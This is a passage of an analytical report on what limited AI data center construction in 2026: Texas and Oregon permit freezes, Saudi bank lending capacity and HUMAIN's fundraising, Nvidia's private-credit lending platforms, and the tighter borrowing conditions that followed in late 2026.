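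Nexus Data Centers needed one of these permits for most of the power at a campus it is building for Anthropic, about an hour south of Dallas. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026), a newsletter from the energy data company Cleanview, reports that the campus's power plant won't connect to any utility. Nexus's first permit covered engines of about 490 MW, out of a planned 1.6 GW. Before it had the second permit, Nexus lined up a $15 billion loan, helped by Google's guarantee of Anthropic's lease and power payments. So lenders don't always wait for every permit if a rich enough company backs the project.

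Many other developers already had all the permits they needed for the time being. Thomas counted 24 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers with permits in mid-November, about 21 GW of it approved before the freeze and 2.9 GW after. Only about 3 GW was operating or under construction, and the rest was waiting for a developer or customer to go ahead. A shortage of air permits therefore can't have been the main limit on most of that capacity. It could still limit sites like the Nexus campus, where construction was well under way with only part of the power permitted.

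### The 35 permitting actions

FracTracker and the consumer group Public Citizen identified 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after Abbott ordered the moratorium, Baddour (2026) reported on 19 October in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. TCEQ replied that it was complying with the order, according to Foxhall (2026) in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*.

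The agency then changed course, suspending the permits in question and shutting down its online filing system, Foxhall (2026) reported on 21 October in *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute*. Developers had to submit paper applications for staff to review. The suspension covered notices for stormwater from construction sites, but certifications of air emissions seemed to continue as before, according to Larned (2026), in *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*.

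This may be partly because the filing system was automated and could approve a routine notice before any employee had checked whether the site was for a data center. The approvals still mattered because a builder needs stormwater coverage before it can clear a large site.

The 35 actions show that the freeze was incomplete, but it seems to have worked much better on the large gas plants that had prompted it. For almost two months, Cleanview, which checks the state's air permit database every day, saw no permits for gas plants meant to supply data centers.

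### The restart, and SpaceX's permit

The eight-week freeze ended soon after Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. On 13 November his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect communities, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) reports that TCEQ resumed permitting the following Monday.

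Abbott's September letter had told the agency to wait until ERCOT "completes its review". By early November ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects but didn't plan to report its full findings until 10 December, so the restart came earlier than the letter suggested. Public Citizen objected that residents hadn't seen the results and called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, received one of the first permits after the freeze, for a data center outside Brownsville. It is sometimes called the Starbase project, after the company's nearby launch site. It isn't clear whether this permit was the first, because TCEQ approved several on-site gas plants within a few days.

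SpaceX had asked to install 35 gas turbines totaling about 748 MW near the Port of Brownsville, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). The application capped nitrogen oxide emissions at 1.14 tons below a federal permit threshold. Developers have reason to stay just under such thresholds because Texas doesn't let a new major source of pollution use a standard permit, a ready-made authorization with fixed conditions.

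Thomas reports that satellite images show SpaceX began installing the turbines before it had the permit. The freeze may therefore have delayed this site by less than eight weeks, or not at all.

### Oregon extends its freeze

Oregon had already frozen data center development on state land. On 9 October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until 1 July 2027, according to Barkin and colleagues. The extension also affects data centers on private land. Because it has a fixed end date, developers can plan around it more easily than around New York's.

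### What Washington can do about a local ban

President Trump criticized Hochul's pause and has signed orders to speed up data center construction. The main one, from July 2025, directed federal agencies to simplify environmental reviews and permits for large AI data centers, generally those needing more than 100 MW, and to make federal land available for them.

These orders can't cancel a local ban, because a president can direct federal agencies but has no authority over zoning. Most private data centers need few federal approvals, so speeding those up doesn't help much if a county refuses to rezone the land. Building on federal land would avoid much of this problem, though the site would still need power.

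Federal law matters for air permits, which states largely issue under the Clean Air Act. But the act lets states set stricter limits than the federal government's, so Washington can't make every state as permissive as it would like. It has even less influence over grid connections in Texas, because ERCOT's grid is mostly outside the federal energy regulator's control.

Congress could go much further by voiding local bans or giving the decision to a federal agency. It can override local rules that affect interstate commerce, and it has done so for other infrastructure. Under a 1996 law, towns keep their zoning power over cell towers but can't effectively prohibit wireless service. For interstate gas pipelines, a federal commission approves the route, and the company can then force landowners to sell the rights it needs. However, the Supreme Court doesn't let Congress order local officials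 to carry out a federal program.

Washington didn't seem close to overriding state or local rules on data centers. In a December 2025 order, Trump asked advisers to draft a bill that would override many state AI laws, but he told them not to propose overriding lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The federal bills that the law firm McGuireWoods highlighted in August 2026 would have added protections for electricity customers or halted construction.

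Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced the best-known moratorium bill on 25 March. It would halt construction of new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones until Congress passed a broad AI law. That law would have to require government review of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the wealth AI creates and let communities reject data centers. The bill would also make the Energy Department publish information about each project from the land purchase onward, which would largely end secret deals.

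Thompson and Richesin thought the bill's breadth and vagueness suggested "theatrics". The bill had little chance of passing a Congress with Republican majorities in both chambers. If it did pass, the halt could last for years, because Congress would have to agree on almost every disputed question about AI before construction could resume.

### Why one state can matter more than hundreds of towns

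Texas covers about 7% of US land, roughly twice the area that 500 local bans would cover if they were similar in size to those on The Information's June list. Planned construction matters more than land area. Barkin and colleagues estimate that Texas will add about 18 GW of capacity in 2028, almost 30% of the US total for that year. They found roughly 20 GW of planned capacity in all the places with local restrictions.

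Those amounts are similar, but a state freeze can stop a larger share of the projects it covers. Barkin and colleagues expected local restrictions to delay only 1.5 GW of the 20 GW. Most of the other projects already had legal protection from the new rules or wouldn't need the paused approval until the pause ended. A developer with a vested right under local zoning can still need a state air permit, and a developer with many buildings may need several such permits over the years.

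A state freeze is also harder for developers to avoid than a local ban, because moving to another county doesn't help. They have to wait or move to another state, where they may have to start again with a new utility and a new place in the queue for power.

But a governor who can stop permits with a letter can restart them just as easily, while Monterey Park's ban stays until voters repeal it. New York's freeze would also affect national construction less than Texas's, even if it lasted much longer, because New York's entire queue of requests was about 12 GW, compared with 474 GW in Texas. Barkin and colleagues thought some Texas projects could absorb a freeze that ended around December. The Texas freeze ended in mid-November, so any effect on national construction was probably small.

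## Why Saudi banks cannot pay for the kingdom's planned data centers alone

The Saudi state is the main promoter of AI data centers in the kingdom, so a developer there is far less likely to lose a permit than one in New York or Texas. Saudi Arabia is therefore a useful test of the other half of The Next Web's claim, that capital now limits construction. Its banks are healthy and its government is rich, but the plans are very large for a country with less than half a gigawatt of data centers in operation.

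### How a data center is financed

The owners of a data center put in equity, and lenders provide debt. Lenders accept a lower return because they have first claim on the income. The owners keep whatever is left, so they gain the most if the project does well and lose their money first if it fails.

A construction loan pays out in stages as the work proceeds. The building earns no rent during this time, so delays are dangerous for the lender, who usually wants a contractor to promise a fixed price and a completion date. Once the tenant moves in, the biggest risk has passed, and the developer can replace the loan with a longer and cheaper one. After a few years of steady rent, it may refinance again with bonds sold to insurers and pension funds. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers plan this sequence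 early.

In project finance, the lenders can usually claim only the project's own income, so the size of the loan depends on the lease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 100 MW data center costs $1.2 billion without its computers and earns $130 million a year after expenses. Lenders want a margin of safety, so they may require this income to be 1.3 times the yearly loan payment, which limits the payment to $100 million. If the loan has to be repaid by the end of the lease, the most the developer can borrow is:

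loan = yearly payment × (1 − (1 + interest rate)^−years) ÷ interest rate

| Invented case | Interest rate | Required margin | Largest loan | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tenant, 15-year lease | 7% | 1.3 | $911 million | 76% |
| Strong tenant, 7-year lease | 7% | 1.3 | $539 million | 45% |
| Weak tenant, 15-year lease | 9% | 1.6 | $655 million | 55% |

The owners have to supply the rest of the money. With the strong tenant, shortening the lease from 15 years to 7 raises their share from $289 million to $661 million. Lenders can reduce this increase by allowing a balloon, a large final payment that the developer expects to cover with a new loan. The developer then depends on what lenders will offer years later.

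### Why lenders care about the tenant and the chips

A young AI company may be a risky tenant for a 15-year lease even if it is growing fast. A richer company can solve this by promising to pay if the tenant doesn't. Google did this for the Nexus campus in Texas, where it backs the senior debt (the part with first claim on the income) in a $16 billion package. The investment firm Eagle Point is lending about $1.3 billion toward the campus (Dina, 2026, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*).

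Chips are harder to lend against than buildings because a building can last for decades, while a chip may be profitable for only a few years before newer ones do the same work more cheaply. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, closed a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026 that runs for about five years. The customer contracts behind the loan average about three years, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

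For roughly the last two years of that loan, the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers at a good enough price. It may well find them, since the rent for Nvidia's older H100 chip rose between October 2025 and March 2026, but lenders can't count on chips still being scarce in 2030.

### The $32 billion estimate

Kurt Davis Jr., who wrote the Alvarez & Marsal study and heads the firm's debt and capital advisory business in the Middle East and Africa, compares two scenarios for Saudi Arabia. In one, data center capacity grows from roughly 410 MW to 1 GW by 2030, as forecast. In the other, developers open half of what they have announced.

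| | Forecast growth | Half of announced projects |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 620 MW added | 2.5–3 GW |
| Cost of the buildings | $7–9 billion | $28–42 billion |
| Debt, at 50–75% of the cost | $3.5–7 billion | $14–32 billion |
| Debt as a share of banks' private-sector loans | Less than 1% | About 1.5–3.5% |

The last figure for announced projects is a calculation from the study's total of 3.4 trillion riyals in private-sector loans, or about $907 billion.

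The study's estimate of up to $32 billion of debt is for half of all the projects announced in the kingdom. Semafor's coverage makes it easy to misread this as half of HUMAIN's target, because it mentions that the state's AI company wants more than 6 GW and then gives the debt needed for "even half of that". The study's figure implies a total of 5 to 6 GW for all announced projects, which is surprisingly less than the 6.4 to 6.6 GW that HUMAIN alone wants. This is probably because HUMAIN's target runs to 2034, while the study is about 2030.

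The study assumes that a building costs $11 million to $14 million per megawatt and that debt covers part of this, so each gigawatt needs $5.5 billion to $10.5 billion of debt. The $32 billion figure uses the highest capacity, cost and share of debt. Using the middle of each range gives about $21 billion, or just under $8 billion per gigawatt.

These costs leave out the computers. Several Saudi projects suggest that the figure for the buildings alone is about right. The developer DataVolt expects to spend about $500 million on a 44 MW site in Riyadh, or $11.4 million per megawatt. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts a HUMAIN construction contract at an estimated $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. EnterpriseAM reported that HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, once priced the company's whole plan at about $77 billion, or $11.7 million per megawatt, so he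 was probably leaving out the chips too.

The data centers would cost far more with chips included. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in Memphis works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, and at that price 2.5 to 3 GW would cost $95 billion to $114 billion. Saudi Arabia might not have to raise all of it, because an American company that leases a building may bring its own chips. But if HUMAIN buys the chips and rents out computing power, it would need financing for them.

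Davis writes that the larger sum would take "broader syndication than Saudi banks have previously assembled for this sector". Syndication means that several lenders share a loan. Davis compares the sum with past loans to a very young industry and doesn't say that the banks lack the money. Semafor's paraphrase makes a slightly stronger claim than the study, and The Next Web's headline makes a much stronger one by using "cannot".

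The study's claim that capital is not the constraint also deserves some caution, because Alvarez & Marsal sells advice on raising this kind of debt and has an interest in persuading developers that projects with the right contracts can borrow. The study names no Saudi project that had power, chips and a tenant but failed for lack of a loan, which would have been the best evidence for The Next Web's claim.

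Its case for demand is also weak. Davis notes that Saudi Arabia has about 12 watts of data center capacity per person, while the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have close to 50. But American data centers serve customers worldwide, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much capacity Saudi Arabia could rent out.

### What Saudi banks can lend

Saudi banks had 3.5 trillion riyals (about $933 billion) of outstanding loans in October 2026, 7.1% more than a year earlier, according to central bank data in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026). The paper reported in December that the rating agency Fitch expects lending to grow by 7% in 2026 and 8% in 2027.

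Loan growth of 8% would add about $75 billion in a year. If the banks lent the full $32 billion for data centers evenly over four years, it would take up about 11% of that growth. That would be a large share for one new industry, but the amount alone would not stop the banks from lending it.

**Deposits** are a more serious limit. Banks fund loans most cheaply from the balances in customers' current accounts. In 2024 Saudi banks' loans grew by 371.8 billion riyals and their deposits by only 218.9 billion, according to S&P figures in Arab News' *Saudi banks weathering external debt surge amid Vision 2030 push*. The difference was about $41 billion, more than the highest estimate for data center debt, and the banks covered part of it by borrowing abroad.

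At the end of 2025, Saudi banks' loans equaled 113% of their deposits, up from 110% a year earlier, according to Fitch figures in TradeArabia. The central bank sets a ceiling of 90%, but an investment executive quoted in Argaam's *Saudi banks retain solid credit expansion buffer despite LDR gap* says every bank is below it. The two ratios must be calculated differently, presumably because the central bank counts other long-term funding, such as bonds, alongside deposits.

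The gap has not closed since. Deposits rose 2.7% in the second quarter of 2026 (Narayanan, *Saudi banks' deposits up 2.7% in Q2 as lending also grows*, 2026) but fell in July (MEED, *Saudi bank deposits fall as credit growth slows*, 2026). Fitch now considers the shortfall structural (MEED, *Saudi bank liquidity to stay tight in 2027*, November 2026).

Customers have also moved money into savings and fixed-term accounts, which pay more interest. The share of deposits in these accounts reached a record in October, and the banks' profits fell 9% from a year earlier, ending 30 months of growth. So banks can probably keep lending, but at higher rates.

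Saudi banks are financially healthy. MEED's *Saudi lenders readjust to lower lending and deposit climate* (2026) describes strong profits, few bad loans and solid capital in September. S&P expected the banks' net foreign debt to reach only 4.1% of their lending by the end of 2028. SAMA, the Saudi central bank, says the IMF has endorsed its approach to the risks of funding in foreign currencies.

Limits on lending to a single borrower matter because so many of the plans involve HUMAIN. Under the international Basel standards, a bank normally can't expose more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. A hypothetical bank with $20 billion of core capital could therefore lend such a group at most $5 billion.

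Separate data center projects can depend on the same tenant. At DataVolt's Riyadh site, HUMAIN has agreed to take 36 of the 44 MW, and banks are expected to provide about three-quarters of the cost. If the owners of ten different buildings all relied on HUMAIN's rent to repay their loans, HUMAIN's failure would make it harder for all ten to repay. Supervisors may then treat the owners as connected borrowers, and a careful bank would do so even if supervisors did not.

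**Long loans** are difficult for any bank to fund because depositors can withdraw their money long before a 15-year loan ends. S&P Global warned that this mismatch was growing in Saudi Arabia after years of strong mortgage lending. Banks can lend for the construction period and a few years afterwards, then let longer-term investors take over the financing. Alvarez & Marsal suggests sukuk, Islamic bonds that pay investors out of an asset's income rather than paying interest, because insurers, pension funds and wealthy families buy them.

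**Competing projects** need the same lenders. According to the study, planned project finance totals $100 billion to $150 billion under Vision 2030, the government's program to reduce the economy's dependence on oil. The top estimate for data centers is a fifth to a third of that. However, the government has been scaling back, and Fitch expected it to award fewer projects in 2026. Canceling projects such as resorts and railways leaves banks more room to lend for data centers.

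The need for outside lenders isn't unique to Saudi Arabia. In December 2025, a JPMorgan banker said that American data center deals had outgrown what any one of several bond markets could absorb and that "It's going to take all of them," according to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025).

### HUMAIN looks for outside money

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025 and paid for most of its early growth. Davis told Fortune that PIF now wants its companies to take less money from the state (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). HUMAIN has since approached almost every kind of investor.

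| Date | Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AirTrunk, a data center company part-owned by Blackstone | About $3 billion to start | Partnership |
| January 2026 | Saudi National Infrastructure Fund | Up to $1.2 billion | Non-binding framework |
| May 2026 | Loans and other financing, with advice from Goldman Sachs | At least $5.3 billion | Planned |
| September 2026 | New fund for Saudi and foreign investors | $2.5 billion | Planned |
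| November 2026 | Saudi Aramco | $2.6 billion in cash | Completed deal |
| November 2026 | National Infrastructure Fund | Up to $667 million | Signed loans |

The AirTrunk figure comes from Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025). The Goldman Sachs package, which Maccioni reported for Reuters, would cover chips as well as buildings. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the September fund would help pay for 250 MW and perhaps eventually 1 GW.

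Aramco, the state oil company, made the largest firm commitment. It took 49% of HUMAIN and left PIF with 51% (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Aramco also contributed computing equipment and other AI assets. The deal gives HUMAIN a second rich owner, but Aramco's money hardly counts as outside capital because the Saudi state controls Aramco too.

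Between September and November, HUMAIN also raised its 2030 target from 1.9 GW to 3 GW. At Alvarez & Marsal's prices, the buildings for 3 GW would cost $33 billion to $42 billion. If lenders covered 75% of that, the owners would still need $8 billion to $10.5 billion of equity. Aramco's cash would cover about a quarter to a third of that equity if HUMAIN spent it all on buildings, but HUMAIN also has to buy chips.

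HUMAIN also plans to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Davis considers the timing a problem because the company would be asking the public to invest halfway through construction, with most of its spending still to come. But a listing would help HUMAIN borrow, since lenders could study its audited accounts.

The November loans came from a state fund and covered just over half of the January framework. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that they pay for chips and power infrastructure. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million is for about 25 MW of chips and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW.

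Nexithon interprets the larger loan as a bet that grid connections will become the bottleneck. Alvarez & Marsal's study partly supports this. It says early on that financing matters more than land, power or demand, but later calls the grid connection "the binding consideration in the Kingdom" for construction. It advises developers to make a confirmed connection schedule a condition for completing the loan. A Saudi project could therefore fail to get a loan because it has no power, which would look from outside like a shortage of capital.

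A lack of customers could be another limit. In October HUMAIN expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An American tenant with a strong credit rating would make a building much easier to finance, but 50 MW is less than 2% of the capacity HUMAIN wants to open by 2030.

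Investment funds can take risks that banks avoid, but they expect higher returns. Private credit funds will lend against a building that is unfinished or only partly leased, and Davis estimates that competition between them and banks can lower a developer's interest rate by half to one percentage point. By early August, KKR, one of the six firms in Nvidia's lending consortium, had set aside part of a new infrastructure fund for technology projects in the Gulf, but this doesn't commit it to any particular Saudi project.

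### War and chip exports

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), Iran claimed in April to have hit an Oracle data center in the UAE, but the UAE denied it. Days later, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened technology sites in a video that showed Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion project in the UAE.

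None of the three damaged sites was in Saudi Arabia, and HUMAIN said in September that its timetable hadn't changed. But the danger remained on 18 November, when an Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) headline reported that Saudi Arabia had condemned Iranian attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait.

A strike can damage the building and stop the rent, and ordinary insurance often excludes war. Lenders can ask for special insurance, a government guarantee or a higher interest rate. In the invented example above, raising the strong tenant's rate from 7% to 9% would cut the largest 15-year loan from $911 million to $806 million, so the owners would have to put in another $105 million.

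War could also weaken the banks just as the projects become riskier. Much of the Gulf's oil leaves through the Strait of Hormuz, and oil income supports the government's budget and the banks' deposits. Fitch's forecast of 8% lending growth assumes that tensions ease and that oil shipments through the strait recover during 2027. The agency still kept Saudi Arabia's credit rating at A+ in July, citing the government's large reserves, according to Arab News' *Fitch affirms Saudi Arabia’s ‘A+’ rating with stable outlook* (2026). That rating helps HUMAIN because its lenders are partly relying on state support.

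Access to advanced chips is a separate risk. In 2026 the United States gave the UAE an export status that lets its AI company G42 buy them without a license until 2027. Saudi Arabia had no such status as of September. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Fortune that HUMAIN wants outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

Lenders also have to consider chip supply, because an AI data center that can't get chips may earn no rent, however well the building is financed. American policy can therefore still make chip supply the limit on a Saudi project.

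## Nvidia's lending platforms and the move to private credit, August to December 2026

Like HUMAIN, but on a larger scale, many of Nvidia's customers want more computing power than they can pay for themselves. On 10 August 2026 Nvidia announced lending platforms for them with the bank Goldman Sachs and five investment firms: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR. The headline figure was more than $500 billion, much of which would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets.

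### What the six firms agreed to

Under the plan, a separate company borrows money, buys Nvidia chips, leases them to an AI company and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. The chips secure the loan, so if the AI company stops paying, the lenders can lease the chips to someone else. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that one of these separate companies could borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time.

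The lenders would mostly be the insurers and retirement funds whose money the six firms manage. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) expects the firms to package much of the debt into securities and spread it among many such investors. Each firm chooses its own deals but asks Nvidia for a share of them.

Very little of the $500 billion was firm in August, when the final agreements were still unsigned. NVIDIA says the figure is what the platforms are "designed to mobilize over time", not a single fund. Many deals already in progress would count toward the total, according to Brush and colleagues, so the amount of new money could be much smaller.

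Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips, had already set up a similar platform with two of the same firms, as Converge Digest's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone Launch AI XPV Platform* describes.

In some projects Nvidia would also cover part of the loss if the chips turned out to be worth less than lenders had expected. This support could reach 25% of "an opportunity" and should persuade lenders to accept a lower interest rate. *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the technology writer Ben Thompson therefore calls it "in a certain sense, a price cut". Felix Wang of Hedgeye, a research firm, made a similar point to Bloomberg and warned that if customers buy chips with borrowed money, demand for chips will depend more on how willing lenders are to lend.

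### Following one dollar

Critics call Nvidia's earlier deals circular because some of the money it gives customers comes back as sales. The Next Web puts Nvidia's commitments to buy stakes in AI companies at more than $40 billion in 2026.

Suppose Nvidia pays $1 for shares in an AI startup. The startup spends the dollar on renting computing power, and the company it rents from spends it on Nvidia chips. (In practice, some of the rent would go to electricity and other costs.) Nvidia now has its dollar back, $1 of recorded sales and the shares. If the chips cost 30 cents to make (an invented figure), Nvidia has in effect paid 30 cents for $1 of shares.

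That trade may turn out to be excellent, but the sale is poor evidence that anyone would have bought the chips with their own money, so Nvidia's revenue can overstate demand. This is no longer a concern if the startup's customers eventually pay enough to cover its computing costs.

A guarantee has a similar effect, although Nvidia pays nothing at first. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Nvidia announced a $105 billion guarantee in August for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will use, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. A lender pays for the chips, and Nvidia may have to repay the lender if OpenAI can't.

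With the new platforms, the money comes from insurers or pension funds, and the firm investing it is supposed to judge the project independently, so someone other than Nvidia now has to believe that the AI company will pay its bills. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought this eased the concern about circular financing because outsiders would provide most of the capital.

This is a good reply, but some of the lease payments may still come from Nvidia's money if Nvidia also owns shares in the AI company that leases the chips. The firms arranging the loans also have reasons to want many deals. Goldman, for example, hopes to lead the public bond sales, and banks earn fees on those sales however the bonds later perform.

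In *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia's $500 Billion Financing Pitch*, Campbell interpreted the announcement as a sign that Nvidia was moving away from its role as a financier. The OpenAI guarantee is a reason to qualify that interpretation. Nvidia had discussed backing as much as $250 billion for OpenAI, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, reportedly cut the amount to $105 billion.

Kress said in November that the guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. It therefore can't help a project that stalls earlier because a town refuses permission or a utility can't supply power.

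### How much the largest companies spend and owe

On 11 May the rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle and CoreWeave to $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*). Nvidia's $500 billion, spread over several years, is less than Moody's expected these six companies to spend in 2026 alone.

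The largest companies still pay for most of this themselves. Goldman Sachs expects the world's hyperscale companies to issue $250 billion of debt in fiscal 2026 and $420 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). That is about 32% of the capital spending Moody's forecasts for 2026 and a little over 42% of its forecast for 2027. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts may cover different companies and some new debt replaces old debt. But it suggests that even the richest companies are coming to depend more on lenders.

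The Next Web also cites an estimate of about $1.65 trillion for Big Tech's "off-balance-sheet AI commitments", but doesn't define the term. It usually means promises to pay that a company doesn't yet record as debt. A signed lease on an unfinished data center is a typical example, because under US accounting rules a lease goes on the balance sheet only when it begins. Chip orders and long-term electricity contracts can also count.

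According to Moody's, the three largest companies had $379 billion of leases that hadn't begun, on top of $209 billion of existing lease obligations. The $379 billion is less than a quarter of the $1.65 trillion estimate, which presumably includes more companies, other kinds of contracts or both. Adding either figure to one year's capital spending would overstate what companies owe that year, because they pay rent over many years.

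In May, Moody's considered the shortage of semiconductors, especially memory chips, a more acute problem than local opposition, and it didn't think capital was the tightest limit either. The Next Web came to the opposite view three months later.

### Borrowing gets harder, August to October

In April lenders were still eager to lend. QTS, a data center operator owned by Blackstone, sold its first public investment-grade bond at a yield 1.375 percentage points above that of US government bonds. According to Treasury & Risk (2026), that gap was about a quarter of a point smaller than the banks had first suggested to investors.

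Some banks were becoming uneasy by the time of Nvidia's announcement. Five days earlier, *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) reported that the banks behind the $15 billion loan for Anthropic's Nexus campus in Texas planned to refinance it in the bond market as soon as the developer had drawn the money. The campus still got its financing in August, which is evidence against a general shortage of capital at the time.

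Over the next three months, several other borrowers had to pay more, change their plans or raise less:

| Date in 2026 | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September | CleanSpark, building for Meta | Sold $2.3 billion of bonds at a discount |
| October | AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy | Paused or pulled plans to list their shares |
| October | Volta, for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway | Marketed $5 billion of debt at high interest rates |
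| October | Nebius, which rents out AI chips | Dropped plans for a bond and took a $3.5 billion bank loan |
| November | QTS | Cut a debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million |

CleanSpark's bond is a useful test because the tenant, Meta, has a strong credit rating. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner, had to make big concessions. According to 董's Chinese account of that article, *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, CleanSpark agreed to pay 7.875% interest and repay the principal in installments, and investors paid only 98.5 cents on the dollar. On $2.3 billion of bonds, that discount cost CleanSpark about $35 million.

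All four data center bond deals with low credit ratings since July had been sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. But by the end of September no developer had been forced to withdraw a major deal, and a portfolio manager at Manulife described the change as a matter of concessions. Many companies cared more about opening quickly than about borrowing costs.

Power delays at one data center could also make loans harder to get for others. In late September Oracle told the developer of a New Mexico data center that delays in the electricity supply were beyond Oracle's control and should excuse or postpone its obligations. People familiar with the project's $18 billion loan said Oracle would have to pay rent even if the site got no power, but one banker thought the dispute might still lead banks to demand stricter terms.

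The share listings matter because lenders want owners to put in some of the money. *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off* (Mark, 2026) reports that the three companies changed their plans within about a week. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) treats the Norwegian deal's provision tied to credit ratings as another sign that lenders were nervous.

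### After the fall in AI shares on 5 November

On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost $2.5 trillion in value as technology shares fell. Investors had become less sure how fast AI would grow, and the midterm results two days earlier had made them more worried about oversight of data centers.

Lenders reacted within days, and Reuters reported on 9 November that some banks were now reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from companies such as Google. A few weeks earlier, banks had been eager for this business. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said debt investors' books had "become full" and that they were deciding whether to lend any more that year.

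Even the strongest companies had to pay more to borrow. By then the extra yield on hyperscale companies' 10-year debt over government bonds had risen by about 0.5 percentage points since the start of the year, compared with about 0.2 points for high-quality industrial companies with no tie to AI. So perhaps 0.3 points of the increase was related to AI, a small added cost for companies with enormous profits.

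QTS had trouble borrowing despite a strong credit rating. In July, KBRA (2026) gave a preliminary A+ to debt backed by 12 finished QTS data centers, all fully leased to investment-grade tenants. But when QTS tried to borrow about $800 million through the same entity, some investors thought the interest rate was too low. Others had little room for more QTS debt because the company had already borrowed from this market several times. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says Blackstone, QTS's owner, chose to borrow less rather than pay much more.

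The smaller deal included seven-year notes at about 2.45 percentage points above the benchmark rate. In an earlier placement, QTS paid 1.60 points above government bonds for the same term, according to New Project Media's *QTS nets USD 1.7bn private placement with four banks*.

Junk bonds, issued by borrowers rated below investment grade, were even harder to sell. The market for new AI junk bonds froze for about two months, according to Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026). It reopened on 7 December, when the developers TeraWulf and Applied Digital offered about $6.7 billion of bonds.

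### Expensive money or no money?

When borrowing becomes more expensive, a developer can still build as long as the project remains profitable. Construction stops if costs rise too high for that, or if no lender will offer workable terms.

The increase for QTS was about 0.85 percentage points. In the invented example used for the Saudi projects, the owners of a $1.2 billion data center with a strong tenant and a 15-year lease could borrow $911 million at 7%. At 7.85% they could borrow about $864 million, so they would have to put in another $47 million. Most owners would probably still build.

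The outlook is much worse for a developer with a weak credit rating and a site years from completion. If a project has to return 12% and its loans cost nearly that much, little profit is left to justify the risk. Morgan Stanley strategists expected the four largest hyperscale companies to keep to their investment plans, while lower-rated companies might have to limit their spending, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing*.

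By November, capital was expensive for everyone and probably unavailable for some weaker borrowers. The Next Web's claim fits November better than August, when money was still fairly easy to raise. But even the autumn cases are weak evidence that capital limited total construction. Nebius found another lender. The QTS debt was backed by finished buildings, so raising less didn't leave any of them half built, though it may have left Blackstone with less to spend on new ones.

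The junk bond freeze is the best evidence of a capital shortage, but it lasted about two months, and a developer that already has a loan can keep building for that long without selling another bond.

### Who loses money if demand falls short

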